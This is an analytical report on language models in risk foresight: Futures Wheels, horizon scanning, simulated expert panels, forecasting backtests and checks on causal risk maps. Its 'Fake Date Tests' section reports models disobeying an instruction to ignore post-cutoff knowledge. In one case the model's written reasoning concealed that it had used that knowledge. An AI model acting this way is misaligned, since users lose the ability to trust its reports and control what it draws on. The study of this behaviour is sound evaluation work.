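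The domain experts judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic, and the leaders about 75%. Mean likelihood ran from 3.57 for the griefbot to 3.84 for the toy. The researchers describe this as at least "likely", but 4 is "likely" on their scale and 3 is neither likely nor unlikely. The appendix also compares the experts' average ratings by where the risks came from:

| Source of the risks | Ratings of "systemic" | Likelihood | Plausibility | Novelty |
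|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, agents | 86% | 3.79 | 3.81 | 2.88 |
| Toy, people alone | 68% | 3.71 | 4.06 | 3.11 |
| Toy, people with AI | 54% | 3.46 | 3.81 | 2.75 |
| Griefbot, agents | 78% | 3.71 | 3.86 | 2.95 |
| Griefbot, people alone | 52% | 3.12 | 3.57 | 2.78 |
| Griefbot, people with AI | 66% | 3.75 | 3.90 | 2.89 |
| Death App, agents | 78% | 3.79 | 3.73 | 2.88 |
| Death App, people alone | 63% | 3.81 | 4.04 | 2.98 |
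| Death App, people with AI | 63% | 3.69 | 3.59 | 2.84 |

The agents clearly lead only in the "systemic" column. For the toy and the Death App, raters found the risks proposed by unaided people more plausible. According to the main text, the risks people proposed scored between 1 and 2.3 for novelty, and raters considered them more likely and more severe than the agents' risks. But in the appendix, novelty hardly differed, and the agents' risks got higher severity scores for all three uses. Nearly all the novelty scores are below 3, the middle of the scale, so the typical rater had probably heard of the typical risk before.

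The 93% is higher than any figure in the table, probably because it counts risks that most raters called systemic, while the table counts individual ratings. Counting by majority exaggerates differences, because a risk that 55% of raters call systemic counts fully and one that 45% call systemic doesn't count at all. Only 12% of the unaided experts' griefbot risks were systemic by majority, although about half of all individual ratings of unaided griefbot risks, including those from laypeople, were "systemic".

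### Why the leaders rejected some risks

In the interviews, the leaders set aside risks for five reasons:

| Reason | Example | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Too generic | Data breaches | They happen with any AI |
| The technology would not cause it | Griefbots lead to a collapse of social cohesion | Nobody could trace the collapse back to griefbots |
| Too vague | "Changes in family values" | The phrase could mean almost anything |
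| Individual, not systemic | Children's social skills decline | Society would react against the trend |
| Not a harm | International health services expand | The leader saw nothing negative in it |

The objection about social cohesion concerns a spurious link. Another leader called it a stretch to hold such companies responsible for suicide rates. The problem seems common in the published lists, where weaker social cohesion and heavier burdens on health services appear for all four uses of AI. An agent that has to reach a society-wide consequence in three steps can get to either from almost any starting point, so readers learn little about the starting point from a path that ends in one of them.

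In the objection about children's social skills, the leader expected a "contra movement", which a causal loop diagram would show as a balancing loop. Noah Smith similarly complained that accounts of the polycrisis leave out counteracting effects. The wheel has no way to show them, and the prompts cover what follows from each consequence but not what might stop it.

The leaders also disagreed among themselves. One of the two who reviewed the Death App accepted 58% of its risks as systemic, and the other accepted 92%. The three who reviewed the griefbot accepted between 53% and 78%. With so few reviewers for each use, replacing one could have changed the 75% average quite a lot.

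### Nineteen additions

The leaders added 19 risks, six each for the toy and the griefbot and seven for the Death App. Most involve a particular person in a particular situation. A child might tell the toy about abuse, and neither the school nor the police would find out. Children might grieve when a company discontinues a toy they love. Criminals could use what people confide to a griefbot for blackmail, and bereaved people might stop turning to friends. The Death App could open a grey market in drugs, or give local authorities a way to put pressure on vulnerable groups. Both leaders who reviewed the toy mentioned that its widespread use could create electronic waste, a risk in the environmental category, which the agents had left empty.

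These additions allow a rough estimate of the agents' recall. The leaders recognised three quarters of the 85 agent-made risks they reviewed, or about 64. Adding the leaders' own 19 makes 83, of which the agents had found 77%. The true figure is probably lower, because the leaders named only what occurred to them in an interview, straight after reading a long list that may have steered their thoughts. The additions also did not go through the same filter, and one of them, that griefbots have too many possible uses for anyone to foresee the results, is hardly a risk at all.

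### What the ratings can't show

The "93% systemic" result mostly shows that GPT-4.1 mini can write sentences that fit a definition, so it would be a mistake to read it as a kind of precision. The agents had a definition of "systemic" in their prompt, and the raters saw essentially the same definition beside every risk. The screening of raters may have raised the figure further. Candidates saw one risk that the researchers had already classified as systemic, and only those who agreed could take part, so somebody who says yes to everything would pass. A second example, for which the right answer was no, would have caught such people.

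Each card also showed the raters only the use of AI, the final risk and its impact, not the first-round and second-round consequences that led there. For the griefbot path above, a rater could have judged whether griefbots might overload the courts, but not whether daily use of avatars leads to lawsuits. The study therefore provides no evidence about most of the individual links in the wheels.

Most importantly, nobody checked whether the risks came true. That was unavoidable for the Death App, but chatbot companions were already in wide use, and one of the agents' risks is that the availability of professional mental health expertise "drops sharply". Somebody could look for such a drop, though the statement would be hard to prove wrong because it gives no date, place or amount. An average plausibility of 3.8 means that informed people found the risks believable, but they might have given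 the same score to well-written risks that will never happen. The study included no deliberately false risks to test this.

### When a longer story seems likelier

There is a specific reason to distrust plausibility as a guide to cascades. The conjunction rule of probability states that two things together can never be more likely than either of them alone:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) ≤ P(A)

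Every step added to a story can therefore only keep its probability the same or lower it. One of the agents' griefbot risks is that lawsuits over avatars overload the courts and make the public distrust them. With invented but fairly generous numbers, the story goes like this:

| Step | Chance of this step, given the earlier ones | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| Griefbots become common | 60% | 60% |
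| Families bring many lawsuits over them | 40% | 24% |
| The lawsuits overload the courts | 20% | 4.8% |
| The public loses trust in the courts | 50% | 2.4% |

The four steps would need an average chance of about 84% for the whole story to be more likely than not. The calculation for the hurricane maps was about whether every link on a path was correct, but here the cascade can be very unlikely even if every link is real.

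People often judge a sequence of events to be more likely than one of the events in it. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events, though both together can't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine. A pair of questions about oil, much closer to a link on a risk map, had a similar result. Forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance on its own and a 0.36% chance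 together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

A Futures Wheel produces stories of this kind, in which each step supplies a reason for the next. We don't know whether Fröhling and colleagues' raters made the error. Finding out would require showing one group only the final impact and another group the whole path. Asking for counts instead of percentages might reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate the percentage of men who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who had had one and were over 55. The second group got a higher figure from 65% of students, but from only 25% when the question asked how many men out of 100.

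An unlikely cascade can still deserve attention. A 2.4% chance of a serious loss of trust in the courts would interest a justice ministry, and the same loss could also happen in other ways. But ranking cascades by how convincing they sound is risky, because it may favour the ones with the most steps.

### Agents for breadth, experts for judgement

Fröhling and colleagues recommend using agents for early exploration, where the aim is to miss as little as possible, and having people judge plausibility and cultural context. They argue that people tend to miss systemic risks because they undervalue distant outcomes, misread feedback and neglect rare disasters. Agents can suggest many such risks with little effort, and the leaders said that the lists were broader than they would have expected and gave them a starting point. But the agents' risks often lacked context, and some did not follow from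 the technology at all. The researchers also want people involved because a group that has argued over its risks is more likely to act on them.

This division of labour is sensible as long as the output stays a list of candidates, since an expert can reject a bad one in a minute or so. The study supports it less than the researchers suggest, because they never compared agents followed by experts with experts who were given more time instead. The closest they came was testing people with AI help, which was associated with higher ratings for the griefbot but lower plausibility for the toy and the Death App. The researchers also acknowledge that a model's suggestions may pull people towards familiar ideas, and that models recombine what others have already anticipated.

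Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, came closer to testing the combination. (Bogucka and Quercia also worked on the first study.) Eleven teams of young chatbot users, 40 people in all, built Futures Wheels about chatbot companions. Five teams started from a list of risks by AI practitioners, and six from a list by simulated agents. The average number of risks per team was:

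| | First round | Second round | Third round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners' list | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 15.6 |
| Agents' list | 5.2 | 8.7 | 7.2 | 21.1 |

The whole gain came in the later rounds. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper thinking about systemic harm, and they may be right. But later rounds also produce longer stories, which are less likely under the conjunction rule, and nobody rated the quality of the extra risks. The sample was also small, with only eleven teams.

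The same study has a better test of what models miss. The 45 practitioners named 244 risks in eight brainstorming workshops, and only 108 of these (44%) matched any risk that the models produced. This figure is much lower than the 77% estimated from the leaders' additions, and it is more independent because the practitioners brainstormed without any list to start from.

### Believable one at a time, alike in bulk

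Zhou and colleagues argue that a single model tends towards "consensus" risks, which are plausible and severe but generic. To get more variety, they had agents play stakeholders, such as a parent or a pharmacist, who passed ideas along a network. Giving the highest rank to ideas from stakeholders who linked separate groups raised novelty by about 1.1 points out of 5 over a single model. But the idea rated most novel was that people may rely too much on a chatbot and neglect real relationships, a harm earlier research had already documented. The comparison also included only risks that matched ones the practitioners had already thought of.

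Experts who judge scenarios one at a time don't see how alike they are. In *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026), experts could not tell these older models' scenarios from human ones, yet GPT-4's scenarios had the least varied vocabulary of all. The experts even found GPT-3.5's scenarios more human-like than the human ones, although GPT-3.5 got the worst ratings overall and left many scenarios unfinished. The sameness isn't inevitable, since a version of GPT-3 trained on human scenarios produced broad variety and got the most human-like ratings.

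Newer models don't clearly avoid this sameness. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories that people had posted on an online writing forum. The models' stories were consistently more like each other than the human ones. The most advanced models converged on a generic story that resembled individual human stories, but their stories as a group lacked the variety of the human collection. Telling a model what to avoid, or raising the setting that makes its word choices more random, did little to help. Fröhling and colleagues' thirty nearly identical mixes of risks fit the same pattern, although a scenario about food prices has less room to vary than a short story.

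Sameness matters more in foresight than in most writing, because people use scenarios to prepare for different futures. It can also extend across organisations. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people using ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike. If ten ministries ask the same model for risks, each may get a longer list than its staff would write, but all ten may miss the same risks, such as electronic waste.

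## Horizon scans and risk estimates scored against experts and later events

To depend less on the risks a model learned about in training, a ministry can search new material systematically for early signs of change that may matter later. This is called horizon scanning, and practitioners call the faintest signs weak signals. A scan can suggest new nodes for a risk map, while a risk estimate puts a number on how likely an event is or how strong a link is. Researchers can score both more strictly than a Futures Wheel because they have something to compare them with. They can compare a scan with a human-compiled list or with later events, and an estimate with a human panel's answers.

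### Four stages of a scan

Suppose a food agency wants early warning of threats to wheat. Its analysts first collect several thousand items from news sites, patents, funding announcements and research papers. They filter out the irrelevant ones, which may leave a few dozen, and cluster those that concern the same development. For example, a report of a failed harvest, a seed company's patent and a new research grant might all involve one fungus. Finally, the analysts interpret the cluster by deciding what the fungus might lead to.

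Programs can help at every stage by running searches, ranking results, grouping similar texts and suggesting what a signal means. Suggesting a meaning matters most for a risk map because it adds a link. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) describes weak signals as inherently ambiguous because their meaning depends on uncertain assumptions about how an observation relates to later developments. A supposed signal may be a random fluctuation, or real but too short-lived to matter. The paper's example is asking Microsoft's Copilot whether conjunctivitis in cattle was a weak signal for human health. Copilot clearly treated it as a signal but did not directly answer whether it was a weak one. A rise in web searches about conjunctivitis is harder to interpret because it could come from an outbreak or a popular television programme.

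*Horizon Scanning for Medical Technologies* describes two ways a search can fail. "Noise" is retrieving irrelevant signals, which lowers precision, and "silence" is failing to retrieve relevant text, which lowers recall. A language model that writes signals instead of ranking documents can fail in a third way, by naming a development that no source mentions. Scans are hard to compare even without models because, according to *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, the field has no standard way to report how a team found, selected and ranked its signals.

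### Who uses models, and what they think of them

In mid-2025, the World Economic Forum and the OECD surveyed 167 foresight practitioners from 55 countries and found that about two-thirds used AI (*AI in Strategic Foresight*, 2025). Of these users, 69% used it for trend analysis or clustering, 63% for scenarios and 60% for horizon scanning. The most commonly mentioned benefit was saving time (39%), and only 7% mentioned better quality or scope. The most common concern, at 30%, was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal.

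The survey measures use and opinion, and nobody checked whether the practitioners' scans had improved. Among people who used AI, 43% called it essential or highly useful, compared with 16% of those who did not use it. The survey's organisers take this as a sign that experience makes people appreciate the tools. Opinion could equally be driving use, if people who find the tools useless stop using them.

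In a study published in *Futures* in July 2026, René Rohrbeck, Stephan Szuppa and Julia Schmidt compared two cycles of the Trend Radar, a planning process at Siemens's training arm. People ran the 2023 cycle alone and the 2025 cycle with AI assistance.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to draft a trend profile | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Outside reports analysed | 3 | 16 |
| Trends on the long list | 73 | 87 |
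| Initiatives given priority | 4 | 8 |

The whole cycle took as long as before because it follows Siemens's annual planning calendar. Spending on outside advice and tools rose moderately. Staff chose all the sources before any model read them, and a trend needed two independent sources to reach the long list. These precautions probably kept out many invented trends, but the study did not measure how many of the 87 trends were real or important. The list may have grown simply because it drew on more than five times as many reports, and it grew by only 14 trends. Siemens also kept no systematic record linking each extracted statement to its source passage, so a reviewer could not easily check where a statement came from.

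Comparing the models' specifications doesn't fill this gap. *Comparing Large Language Models For Horizon Scanning* (O'Keefe and Marshall, 2025) compares 25 models on 32 features, such as whether an organisation can run the model on its own computers. Only six features differed between models. ChatGPT-4 drew up the first list of features, and a chain of three chatbots assessed the models with human oversight.

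### Signals that analysts had already found

In health, researchers have counted what a tool finds and misses. In *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence*, Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe AIDOC, a filtering program they built at a British centre that looks for new medical technologies. An analyst marks a few relevant records, and the program ranks the rest by their similarity to up to ten of these, with the most similar first. The analyst then reads some, marks the relevant ones, and the program ranks the remaining records again.

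To test it, the team replayed 12 finished scans in which an analyst had already judged every record. Four of them show how much the results varied:

| Scan | Records | Relevant | Relevant records found after reading half | Share read when the last one turned up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's health, funding calls | 677 | 5 | 100% | 39% |
| AI technologies, clinical trials | 1,727 | 143 | 97% | 70% |
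| Health screening, news | 261 | 57 | 88% | 91% |
| Quantum technologies, news | 1,262 | 254 | 53% | 99% |

Reading half the records in random order would find about half of the relevant ones, so the program was almost no help with quantum technologies. Even in the health screening scan, an analyst who stopped halfway would have missed about seven of the 57 relevant articles. An analyst in a live scan doesn't know how many relevant records remain, which makes it hard to decide when to stop.

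AIDOC's core is a small neural network trained on scientific text, which measures similarity and doesn't generate text. Schmidt and colleagues also tested a version that adds yes-or-no judgements from a small OpenAI model. They compared this version with a 2016 method on four large literature reviews, measuring the share of reading an analyst could skip while still finding 95% of the relevant records. They subtracted 5 percentage points from this share because skipping 5% of the records at random would also leave about 95% of the relevant ones. The new version saved 81.2% of the reading and the older method saved 80.7%, a negligible difference, though the new version needed only one relevant record to start from and the older method was given 15.

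The test can't detect invented signals, because the program only sorts existing records. Recall here only measures agreement with a single analyst, who may have overlooked something. A program that looks for records similar to those already marked may also rank the most novel signal near the bottom, which is a particular concern for horizon scanning.

### Signals that later proved important

Another way to build a reference list is to work backwards from developments that have already happened. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *BackTrend* for 25 AI research topics that were well established by 2024. They searched about 278,000 papers for ideas that were rare at first and then grew. An idea's share of its topic's papers in 2024 had to be at least 1.2 times its previous peak. Two researchers checked the 125 ideas that passed the numerical tests and kept 66 as signals. One was the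 technique of having a language model look up documents before it answers, an early sign within the topic of large language models.

Seven systems then had to name at least ten early signals for each topic, using only evidence from before 2024. They named research problems and methods separately. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest F1, at 10.1%. Its ten most confident answers covered an average of 18.5% of the reference signals, compared with 14.4% for GPT-5.4.

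The F1 makes the systems look worse than they are. Most of the lists they had to match contained only one or two signals, so most of any ten answers were bound to be wrong. A system that gave exactly ten answers each time and found every reference signal once would average an F1 of about 33%. Extra answers don't reduce the coverage figure, but by that measure the best system still missed four-fifths of the signals.

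Many answers came close but addressed a neighbouring problem or were too broad or too narrow. More searching helped up to a point. One system covered 6.6% of the signals without searching for papers, 18.2% with up to eight rounds of searches and 10.4% with no limit on rounds.

*BackTrend* also comes closest to counting invented signals. Two people reviewed 100 of the answers that had matched nothing on the reference list, without seeing the list. One judged 57% to be defensible signals for the period, and the other 49%. So the reference list is probably incomplete, and the true precision is higher than the scores suggest. But these answers did not have to pass the growth tests that the reference signals had passed. The answers judged indefensible were not necessarily invented either, because some may have been real research topics that were too well known to be weak signals.

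Each topic could have two lists, one of problems and one of methods, and 20 of these 50 lists were empty. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues left the empty lists out of the scoring because F1 has no value without a reference signal. The correct answer for those lists was to name nothing, as with the useless hurricane posts, so the scores don't measure whether any system could do that. The results may not carry over to drought or debt, where people don't publish thousands of papers a month about each new idea. The reference signals are also not evidence of causation, because an idea qualifies if it came early and later became prominent within the topic, whether or not it helped the topic grow.

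### Simulated panels that estimate a number

A program needs a strength for each link in a risk map to simulate it. Experts often supply such numbers by the Delphi method, in which they make estimates independently and give their reasons, read an anonymous summary of the others' answers, and then revise. *Scalable Delphi* does the same with five copies of a language model, each playing a different specialist, and tests the results in three ways.

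The first test used public data on how often AI systems succeed on three sets of computer security tasks. The panel saw every system's score except one and had to estimate the missing score. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. Guessing the mean of the other systems' scores would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

Most of this skill came from knowing the systems' names. When the researchers hid the names of both the systems and the tests, the estimates on two of the three sets correlated negatively with the true values (−0.22 and −0.40). With full information, the correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.92. Using such knowledge is legitimate, and human experts do it too, but a panel estimating how strongly a debt crisis affects fertiliser imports won't have a table of twenty similar cases with known answers. The panelists were also overconfident. Their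 plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the set.

The second test repeated two studies in which human specialists had estimated how much language models would help criminals. One study asked how likely an attempt to develop malware would be to succeed if the attackers had a model that could solve a given task. Two human panels had answered, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. GPT-5.1's must have differed from the second panel's by at least 11.6 points, so it would have looked much worse if it had been compared only with that panel. A single panel can therefore be a weak reference, and the Swedish logistics study had no second human group to compare with the first.

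The other study, on ransomware, showed how the wording of a question can mislead a simulated panel. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay give $550,000. The question was about the second figure, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, the product of the two figures and so the average over all victims. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. The researchers needed a human answer to detect the error, but the simulated experts' written reasoning made it easy to fix.

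### The ice sheets

The third test repeated a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much the melting ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would raise sea levels. They gave estimates for four dates between 2050 and 2300, under low and high warming. *Scalable Delphi* describes the model panels as following the human medians in the near term and diverging later. Its figures only partly support this. For 2050 under high warming, the human median was 120 millimetres, while both models' medians were about 65, little more than half as much.

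For 2300 under high warming, GPT-5.1's estimate was still about half the human figure, while Opus 4.1's was close to it. The two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. The original study, which appeared years before their training ended, may well have been in their training data, but their answers suggest they did not simply repeat it.

The researchers then gave GPT-5.1 ice measurements published after the human study, and its median estimates fell by 11 to 28%. Researchers can update a simulated panel with new evidence in an afternoon, whereas reconvening a human panel takes months. It is unknown whether the lower estimates are better, because GPT-5.1 had started well below the human median in some cases and the sea level in 2300 can't yet be measured.

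The two models were trained on much the same literature but still disagreed, so the choice of model matters. In the ransomware study, different specialists played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same specialist played by different models differed by 4.8. After the panelists exchanged arguments, the gap between specialists shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. Five experts played by one model, as in the German energy scenarios, are therefore close to a single expert, and adding a second model would produce more disagreement than adding a sixth role.

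### Grades from economists at the IMF

Models have also graded risk analysis written by others. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) regularly reports on its members' economies, and these reports should explain how trouble in banks and markets could spread to the wider economy and back. In *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, Ganum and Atashbar (2026) had several OpenAI models rate these explanations from 1 to 4 and compared the ratings with those of IMF economists. A rating of 4 means that a report covers the risks well, regardless of their size.

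The more advanced models were 71 to 75% accurate on the 2024 reports, where a rating counted as accurate if it was on the same side of 3 as the economists' rating. A 3.0 would therefore be correct for a report the economists rated 4.0, while a 2.9 would be wrong for one they rated 3.0. The models' overall ratings matched the economists' exactly in at most 5% of cases and were within half a point in 66 to 74%. On yes-or-no questions about the reports, the models agreed with the economists 76 to 81% of the time.

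The models gave higher ratings than the economists did, and their ratings varied less. OpenAI's o1 had an accuracy of 75% and an F1 of 80%, and the economists agreed with 71% of its high ratings. These figures imply that the economists rated about 55% of the reports highly, so a program that gave every report a high rating would have been about 55% accurate. They also imply that o1 gave high ratings to roughly 45% of the reports that the economists had rated below 3.

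A government that used such a model to review a risk map might likewise find that it approves nearly all the good maps but also many that leave out important links. Asking the model how sure it is would not help much. GPT-4.1's average confidence was 86 out of 100, but it agreed with the economists on only 76% of the yes-or-no questions. Ganum and Atashbar found that newer models and a prompt with graded examples raised accuracy on the 2022 reports from 27% with GPT-4o to between 44 and 59%. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

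### Forecasting a crisis after reading about it

Agreement with experts is of little use if the experts are wrong, so economists like to test a forecasting method on the past. In a backtest, they give the method only the data available in, say, November 2008, and compare its forecast with what followed. This works for a statistical model that wasn't fitted to later data, but a language model has been trained on thousands of accounts of the financial crisis. Researchers therefore usually tell it to ignore everything after a certain date.

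Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, a working paper from the Bank of Russia, checked whether models obey. Their first test works like this:

1. The prompt states that today is 15 November 2008 and gives the latest American interest rate, economic growth and inflation.
2. It forbids the model to use any knowledge from after 15 November 2005, apart from those three figures, and asks for a forecast one year ahead.
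3. A second prompt contains the same figures and the same prohibition, but states that today is 15 February 2030.
4. The researchers collect 100 answers to each prompt and compare the two sets.

A model that ignored everything after 2005 would have little reason to answer the two prompts differently, because both contain the same economic information. The researchers repeated the test for 80 dates from 2005 to 2025 with three open models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three failed on the interest rate, growth and inflation, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The gaps between answers were especially large around the financial crisis and the pandemic.

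For November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. When told it was 2008, the models mostly interpreted these numbers as the start of a recession and gave low forecasts. When told it was 2030, they put more weight on inflation and gave higher ones. Kimi-K2 often mentioned events from the years it was told not to use. DeepSeek-V3.1 did not always mention such events and argued from the low interest rate instead, so its explanations were harder to fault. The only reason to suspect that it was using information about 2008 was that it drew the opposite conclusion from the same rate when told it was 2030, which a reader who checked only the written reasoning could easily have missed.

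The second test moves the forbidden period to begin on the forecast date. All three models failed again. Asked for a forecast as of August 2008, when oil prices had only begun to fall, Qwen3 referred to their steep drop in late 2008 and early 2009.

A model can fail the test without having used knowledge of later events. It might treat 2030 differently for another reason, such as science fiction set in that year in its training data. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore also compared different fake dates with each other. The answers shifted somewhat, but mostly by less than between the real and the fake date. A model could also pass despite using knowledge of later events, if it used that knowledge under both the real and the fake date and arrived at the same forecast.

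This affects *BackTrend* too. Three of its seven systems, including the top scorer, had only an instruction in the prompt to keep them from using knowledge from after 2023, so even their low scores may overstate their ability. The same problem applies to risk maps. If a model draws a map "as of January 2022" and includes an arrow from a war in Ukraine to the price of fertiliser, the arrow probably shows only that the model's training data included news from later that year.

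### Questions whose answers nobody knows yet

The clean solution is to ask about events that happen after the model's release. In a live forecasting tournament, people and models answer the same questions before the outcome is known, and the organisers score the answers afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

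*Scalable Delphi* reviews research from 2024 in which models approached the accuracy of human crowds, in one case by searching for information and in another by combining the answers of several models. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are weak evidence of whether models or crowds are more accurate today. Scoring forecasts against later events is also slow. Eliseev and Seleznev point out that few economic statistics are published between a model's release and the time someone wants to evaluate it, and a newer model has usually replaced it by the time there are enough.

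A model can do worse in live use than in a backtest even if it used no later information in the backtest. Its training data may cover the policies, speeches and worries of the past period being tested, but for the present it has only what it can look up. Eliseev and Seleznev call the resulting error context bias. It would especially affect scans for new risks, because a model's training data contains the least about the newest events.

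### When good forecasts hide a missing link

A model could win every forecasting tournament and still produce a poor risk map. Suppose that a gas shortage and a fertiliser shortage each have a 20% chance next year. The two could be unrelated, or a gas shortage could always cause a fertiliser shortage and be its only cause.

| | Unconnected | Gas causes fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a gas shortage | 20% | 20% |
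| Chance of a fertiliser shortage | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of both | 4% | 20% |
| Chance of a fertiliser shortage if there is a gas shortage | 20% | 100% |

A forecaster who answers 20% to the first two questions is perfectly calibrated in both worlds and can expect the same Brier score, 0.16, in each. The chance of both disasters happening together is five times as high in the second world, but the score would not show whether the forecaster knows about the link.

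A conditional question, such as "If there is a gas shortage, will there be a fertiliser shortage?", separates the case where the condition holds from the case where it doesn't. But organisers can score it only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance of coming true, they could score about 20 of every 100 such questions. *Scalable Delphi* also contains conditional estimates of what criminals could do with a better model and how far the sea would rise under a given amount of warming. The researchers compared these with human estimates and had no outcomes to score them against.

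Even a correct answer to a conditional question doesn't show that one event causes another. The invasion of Ukraine caused both the gas shortages and the halt in grain shipments in 2022. A forecaster asked in advance how likely the halt would be if Europe ran short of gas should have given a high probability, because a gas shortage would have been a sign of war. That probability would not justify drawing an arrow from gas to grain on a risk map. No forecasting tournament could test that causal link, because nobody can observe whether the ships would have sailed if Europe had found more gas.

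## How to check a risk map made with a language model

Forecasts can't settle whether an arrow belongs on a risk map, even with backtests and conditional questions, so someone has to check the map itself. Each method of checking finds only some of the errors, as a small example shows.

Suppose a finance ministry asks a language model to map the effects of drought in an invented country. The country gets its electricity from dams, its farms depend on rain, and its government subsidises bread. The model draws six links between six nodes:

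| Link | Polarity | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| Drought → hydropower output | Negative | Yes |
| Drought → harvest | Negative | Yes |
| Hydropower output → harvest | Positive | No |
| Harvest → food prices | Negative | Yes |
| Food prices → unrest | Positive | Yes |
| Food prices → government borrowing | Positive | Yes |

The link from hydropower to the harvest is spurious. In many countries power cuts stop irrigation pumps, but this country has almost no electric pumps. Hydropower output and the harvest fall together only because both need rain. The model also missed a link from hydropower output to government borrowing. When the dams run low, the state electricity company buys diesel, and the government borrows to pay for it. The ministry doesn't know any of this yet, and all six arrows on the map look plausible to it.

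### From the arrow to the study behind it

An analyst can ask the model for the passage behind each link, search the document for its exact words, and read the text around it. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), which tested whether models could find false statements planted in documents, recommends this mechanical search for every finding a model reports. The models coped with one to ten documents at a time but failed badly with 48, so analysts who use a model to help trace links to their sources should give it documents in small batches.

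This step removes links the model supplied from memory and links based on a misreading of the source. It may not remove the spurious link here, because a development bank's report could well contain the sentence "power shortages reduce harvests". The analyst has to follow the footnote to the original study and check where the researchers worked and what they measured. If they studied a country with electric pumps, their result does not support an arrow on this map.

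Tracing an arrow back to a study does not catch errors in the study. It also can't find links missing from the map, because they have no arrow to trace. Izadbakhsh and colleagues had ChatGPT cite passages to support its changes to their population diagram, but did not report how many links failed the check.

### Asking again in other words

The ministry can also ask about each of the 30 ordered pairs in, say, five different wordings and count how often each link appears. This exposes links that depend on an accident of phrasing. It may also turn up the missing link, if one of the wordings happens to prompt the model to think about diesel. (The round trip from map to prose and back is no substitute, because a false link can survive it intact.)

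*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on six published causal diagrams, using five styles of prompt to ask whether one node, A, directly causes another, B. The models wrongly said yes for 40.0% of the pairs in which A affects B only through other nodes, 36.0% of the pairs in which B causes A, and 28.2% of the remaining pairs without a link. With more elaborate prompts, the models often found more real links but also accepted more false ones.

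Asking the models how sure they were did not help much either. They reported at least 80% confidence in more than four-fifths of the indirect and reversed links they wrongly accepted. The share of the five prompts that supported an answer was a better guide on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, and today's leading models would probably accept fewer false links.

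An answer can also be stable and wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, mostly using their own prompts. Each person asked a model every question 50 times. On a hard multiple-choice science test, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. For 28% of the questions, it was consistently wrong for everyone who asked. These are older models on a different task, but the spurious link in the example could also keep appearing. A model trained on many accounts of power cuts stopping pumps will probably mention them however the ministry words the question.

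### The reverse, the mechanism and the shared cause

Follow-up questions can test each arrow on the map. Asking about the reverse link shows whether the model's answer has a basis for the direction or only reflects an association between the two things. If its answers support both directions, either there is a feedback loop or one of the answers is wrong. *A Novel Approach to Eliminating Hallucinations in Large Language Model-Assisted Causal Discovery* (2024) used ten prompts for every link in a diagram about life expectancy. Some were questions about whether a higher or lower value of one variable leads to a higher or lower value of the other, which can also expose a wrong polarity.

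A stricter version uses two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "power cuts reduce this country's harvest" and "power cuts do not reduce this country's harvest". If a model accepts both, a checker can tell it has made an error without knowing the right answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this on pairs of open models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions exposed 30 to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the dataset. In the remaining cases, at least one model was consistently wrong, accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one.

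The ministry can then ask the model to explain the mechanism behind each link. If the model explains that drought raises food prices by shrinking the harvest, and the harvest is already on the map, a direct arrow from drought to food prices is redundant. The model will describe the pumps to explain the spurious link. That explanation is useful to anyone who knows how the country's farms get their water, but it may make the link more convincing to anyone else.

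Asking for a shared cause works best on this error, because drought is already on the map. The analyst can then ask whether, of two years with the same rainfall, the one with less hydropower would have the worse harvest. In *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025), a second model criticised the links that a first had proposed and named several possible shared causes missing from the dataset, such as depression, which can affect sleep, stress and exercise.

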